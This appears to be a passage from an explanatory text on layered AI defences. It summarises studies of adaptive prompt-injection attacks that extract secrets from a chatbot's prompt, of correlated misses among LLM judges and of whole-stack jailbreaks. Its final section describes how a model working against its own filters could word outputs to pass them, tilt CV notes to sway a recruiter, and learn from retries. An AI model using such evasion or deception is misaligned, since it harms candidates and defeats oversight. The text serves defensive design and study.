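If two independent filters each miss 5% of attacks, 1,000 independent attempts have about a 92% chance of at least one success. If 4% of attacks get past both filters, about 61 attempts give the same chance. Adding a third independent 5% filter to the independent pair would cut the chance of a success in 1,000 attempts to about 12%, but 20,000 attempts would bring it back to 92%. Real attempts aren't independent. Some targets resist every attempt, which lowers the chance of success, and an attacker who learns from failures can raise it.

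### An attacker with 500 rounds

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, tested defences singly and in combination against an attacker that learned from its earlier attempts. They built a chatbot on Gemini 2.5 Pro, turned off the model's own safety filters, and put three secrets, including a login token, in its prompt. The attacker, a separate system also running on Gemini, sent ten attacks per round. It rewrote the five best for the next round while also trying new approaches.

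Deep and colleagues made more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations. A program scored each response from 0 to 1. It added 0.30 for each secret, 0.10 for the chatbot's name and 0.05 for each run of seven or more words copied from the prompt. Most of the long tests ran until a response scored at least 0.9 or the attacker had used 500 rounds.

| Configuration | What it does | Round with a score of 0.9 or more |
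|---|---|---|
| No defence | Nothing | By round 9 |
| Input check | Looks for attacks in the user's message, using patterns and a classifier model | 39 |
| Security rules | Tells the model not to reveal secrets | 49 |
| Delimiters | Marks the user's message as data | 84 |
| Instruction hierarchy | Tells the model to rank its prompt above the user's message | 247 |
| Sandwich | Repeats the security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
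| Output filter | Blocks any response that contains text from the prompt | None in 500 rounds |
| All defences | Combines the six defences above | None in 500 rounds |
| All except the output filter | Combines the other five | None in 500 rounds; highest score 0.10 |

Four of the five defences that failed alone are model-side guardrails. The fifth, the input check, sits outside the model, but it failed first. Putting a layer outside the model therefore isn't enough if the layer has to recognise every possible attack.

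Serious leaks tended to come suddenly after many rounds with little or no success. The highest score against the sandwich defence was 0.05 after 25 rounds, but 0.95 by round 277. A company that stopped testing after 25 rounds would have thought the defence was nearly secure. This supports the case Nasr and colleagues made for adaptive testing when they defeated 12 published defences.

The models' normal safety settings alone didn't protect the secrets. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 disclosed everything within 10 rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reveal all three secrets in one response. Each model played both attacker and defender, so Claude's slower result could mean it defends better, attacks worse, or both.

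Deep and colleagues' main finding is that the output filter leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. They ran the filter alone three times and the full combination three times, with 5,000 attacks per run. Six such runs would make 30,000 attacks, so 15,000 may be the total for each configuration.

Either way, the zero is much weaker evidence than it seems. The filter blocks exact text from the prompt, which is all the scoring program counts, so the filter would have blocked nearly anything the program could count. A response that paraphrased the prompt or disguised a secret could have reached the attacker and still scored zero. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that exact matching misses such leaks, and suggest adding a check based on meaning. The attacking system also used scores to choose which attacks to develop, so a long run of zeros gave it little help in finding such leaks.

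The test does show that a filter written in ordinary code can keep a known string, such as a password, out of a response. But a candidate's epilepsy can be described in many ways, so this filter wouldn't keep it out of the recruiter's notes.

The combination without the output filter leaked something in only 23 of 5,000 attacks, and the highest score was 0.10. Leaking one exact secret scores 0.30, so no secret came out in its exact form. Each of the five defences had failed alone within 277 rounds, so combining them helped considerably, even though four relied on the same model. However, this was a single run, and the scoring program could have missed a disguised secret.

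Most of the paper's authors work at Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems. The paper recommends keeping sensitive systems away from the public until a tool like Swept AI has verified their defences. An independent test with a better measure of leaks would be more convincing.

### Why layers miss the same things

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured whether layers of checks on AI agents' actions fail independently, which Deep and colleagues didn't do for their own layers. The test used 1,119 proposed actions, 560 of which a check should have blocked. One layer was a set of 174 hand-written rules that match patterns in an action's text, and the others were language models acting as judges.

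| Pair of layers | Each misses | Both should miss if independent | Both missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The two pairs have similar individual miss rates, but the two judges together missed four times as many harmful actions as the rules and a judge. Yang expresses this as the number of independent layers that would give the same joint miss rate:

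$$n=\frac{\ln P(\text{all miss})}{\ln g}$$

Here $g$ is the geometric mean of the layers' individual miss rates. The two hypothetical filters that each miss 5% and jointly miss 4% count as 1.07 layers. In Yang's tests, two judges counted as between 1.2 and 1.6 layers, while the rules combined with a judge counted as between 1.8 and 2.1. Using judges from different companies gave no clear advantage.

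Some of the overlap arises because certain actions are hard for any judge to assess. Yang estimates that this explains 32% to 62% of the excess, depending on how one measures difficulty, but couldn't establish what causes the rest.

An independent layer can still miss a lot. The rules missed 52.9% of harmful actions on cloud-computing tasks they weren't written for. Improving a layer doesn't necessarily improve the system either. An extra set of rules cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth, but three judges together would already have blocked every additional action it caught. When choosing another layer, the company should count the bad notes that each candidate catches and the existing layers miss.

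The count also depends on what happens to uncertain cases. One of Yang's judges often asked for human review. It missed 1.4% of harmful actions if those requests counted as catches, but 9.8% if they counted as misses. The company can count such requests as catches only if someone reviews the notes before the recruiter relies on them.

Yang's results suggest that mixing rules and judges works better than adding judges, but they don't prove that rules and judges are independent. On another team's set of actions, where every layer missed most cases, the rules and judges were only about halfway between full overlap and independence. No attacker adapted to the checks in any of these tests.

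Similar overlaps appear in general tests of language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more of their errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. A more accurate judge could therefore make fewer errors than a weak one but share a larger proportion of them with the assistant.

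Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate CVs against job descriptions and compared some of the ratings with human ones. For models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between their errors was about 0.65. This probably somewhat overstates how much the models share mistakes, because a questionable human rating makes all the models look wrong in the same direction. But it still suggests that a second model's approval of a CV assessment should not be treated as independent confirmation.

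Choosing models that write differently may reduce the errors they share. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used file compression to measure how much structure the outputs of 38 models had in common. Their measure of shared errors, where zero means no more than chance, fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the most different, so even the most different pairs shared more errors than chance would produce.

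Layers can also fail together because they read the same text. For example, a hidden instruction in a CV can mislead both the assistant and the judge if both read the CV. A judge that reads only the notes won't see the instruction unless the notes repeat it, but it can't tell whether the notes are accurate.

### Attacking the whole stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on two small, older models, using an automated attack that took account of each safeguard. On Vicuna-7B, their main model, 74% of attacks succeeded without safeguards. Used alone, five of the safeguards left that rate almost unchanged, and a sixth lowered it to 65%. The seventh, a separate model that classifies prompts and answers, lowered it to 3%. The combined system therefore depended almost entirely on this classifier, which a different attack method got past 19% of the time.

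They then removed the strong classifier and attacked the other six layers as a single system. The results for the individual layers had suggested that 47% of attacks would get past all six, but 57% did. The best of the six layers alone let through 65%, so combining them still helped, but by less than half as much as the individual results had suggested. An attacker targeting the whole system can look for a text that gets past every layer at once, and some layers also change the input that later layers receive.

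Combining layers also blocked far more harmless requests than expected. Vicuna alone refused 8 of 100 harmless prompts, and the seven-layer system refused 83. When run separately, the layers refused only 60 different prompts between them, so 23 refusals appeared only when the layers ran together. The 100 prompts resembled harmful ones, so the system would probably have refused a smaller share of ordinary requests. Current models may also behave differently. But the test shows why the company should measure both attacks and false alarms on the complete system.

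An attacker who targets only one layer may do much worse against several together. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes an attack that cut one detector's catch rate from 100% to 0%, while the full set of detectors caught all 20 of the same inputs. With a trained classifier removed, the remaining detectors caught 14. The attack wasn't designed to evade the full set, so the result doesn't show how well the layers would resist an attacker who adapted to all of them. With only 20 inputs, the true miss rate could be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. Munirathinam also developed the tool being tested.

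### Layers that fail for different reasons

Munirathinam argues that defences hold up better if they rely on properties that attackers can't easily manipulate, such as where a text came from. Limits on permissions and actions can have the same advantage. *CivicShield*, for example, gives each session a token that specifies which databases and services the session may use, and nothing the user writes can extend those permissions.

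The rebuilt CV assistant already has several layers of this kind.

| Layer | Information it uses | What could make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on the notes | The wording of the notes | Harmful content in unfamiliar wording |
| Judge | The notes and the CV | Unfamiliar wording or a hidden instruction |
| Licence check | The register and a licence number | An outdated register or someone else's number |
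| Fixed address for invitations | The applicant's registration record | Access to the applicant's account |
| Booking rule | The recorded decision | A wrong decision |

Unfamiliar wording could defeat both the filter and the judge, so the company shouldn't simply multiply their miss rates. Such wording doesn't affect the licence check, the invitation address or the booking rule, because none of them reads the notes.

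These layers may still not be fully independent, because one attacker can target several at once. An applicant who hides instructions in a CV is probably more likely than other applicants to enter someone else's licence number. Such layers also have less experimental evidence behind them. Yang's test covered only pattern rules and language models, so the case for combining permission limits with filters rests mainly on how they work.

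Limits on actions also can't correct the notes. In the expected-loss formula, these limits reduce the damage from a successful attack more than the chance of one. The booking rule would stop a persuasive note from getting a rejected candidate an interview, but the recruiter would still read any health information in it. The company could reduce that risk by asking about health and interview adjustments in a separate field that the model can't access. Some candidates would mention their health in their CVs anyway, so the notes would still need a filter.

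### When the model is the adversary

The calculation changes again if the model itself works to produce the forbidden output. Safety training and prompt instructions are model-side guardrails, so the company can't count them as layers against such a model.

Suppose training prevents 90% of bad notes, and two filters each miss 5% of the rest. If all three layers are independent, 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.025% get through. If the model is determined to write bad notes, training prevents none of them and the rate rises to 0.25%. If the second filter also misses 80% of what the first misses, the rate rises to 4%. A model that tried to mislead the recruiter in 10,000 notes a year would get 25 past independent filters, or 400 past these correlated ones.

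Those figures may still be too low, because the model writes the text that the filters read. The 5% miss rates came from test notes, but a model working against the filters can choose wording that is likely to pass. It may not need to invent a qualification or appeal directly to the recruiter. Slightly warmer notes for some candidates and cooler notes for others could influence her, even if every note looks acceptable on its own.

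A filter that reads one note at a time would have little chance of detecting this. The company could have people write notes on a random sample of CVs, then look for consistent differences between those notes and the model's. That might reveal a pattern, but only after the model had influenced some decisions.

If the model writes one note per CV and never receives the result, it can't learn which notes the filters blocked, which may put it at a disadvantage compared with an outside attacker. A retry system that asks the model to rewrite blocked notes removes this disadvantage, especially if it also explains why the filter blocked them. Sending blocked notes to a person instead avoids giving the model another attempt.

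Having a model judge its own output adds little protection, because the judge may have the same aim. A different model is a better judge, but it can share errors with the first, and it has to read text that the first model wrote to deceive it. Several kinds of safety training don't necessarily provide independent protection either. Dung and Mai checked seven safety techniques against seven possible causes of failure, and tentatively concluded that many of the causes affect more than one technique. Their analysis was theoretical and didn't measure how often the techniques fail together.

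Dung and Mai cite a 2024 experimental study by Hubinger and colleagues that gives some reason to take this case seriously. In the study, standard safety training could fail to remove a hidden behaviour that appeared only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. The study doesn't show how often a model would develop such behaviour by itself.

Yang's test comes closest to measuring layers against a determined model, because it assumes the agent is already compromised and checks only the actions the agent proposes. But the actions came from a fixed collection, and nobody adapted them to get past the checks. Yang warns that someone familiar with the rules could word a harmful action to avoid every pattern. The 1.3% joint miss rate therefore isn't an upper limit on how often a determined model would succeed.

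Limits on permissions work regardless of what the model writes. If the assistant has no email tool and no other network access, it can't email a CV to an outsider. The mask on the original assistant's "decision" field also continues to work, but the model could still exclude any candidate by returning "reject", and a filter on the notes would have nothing to block.
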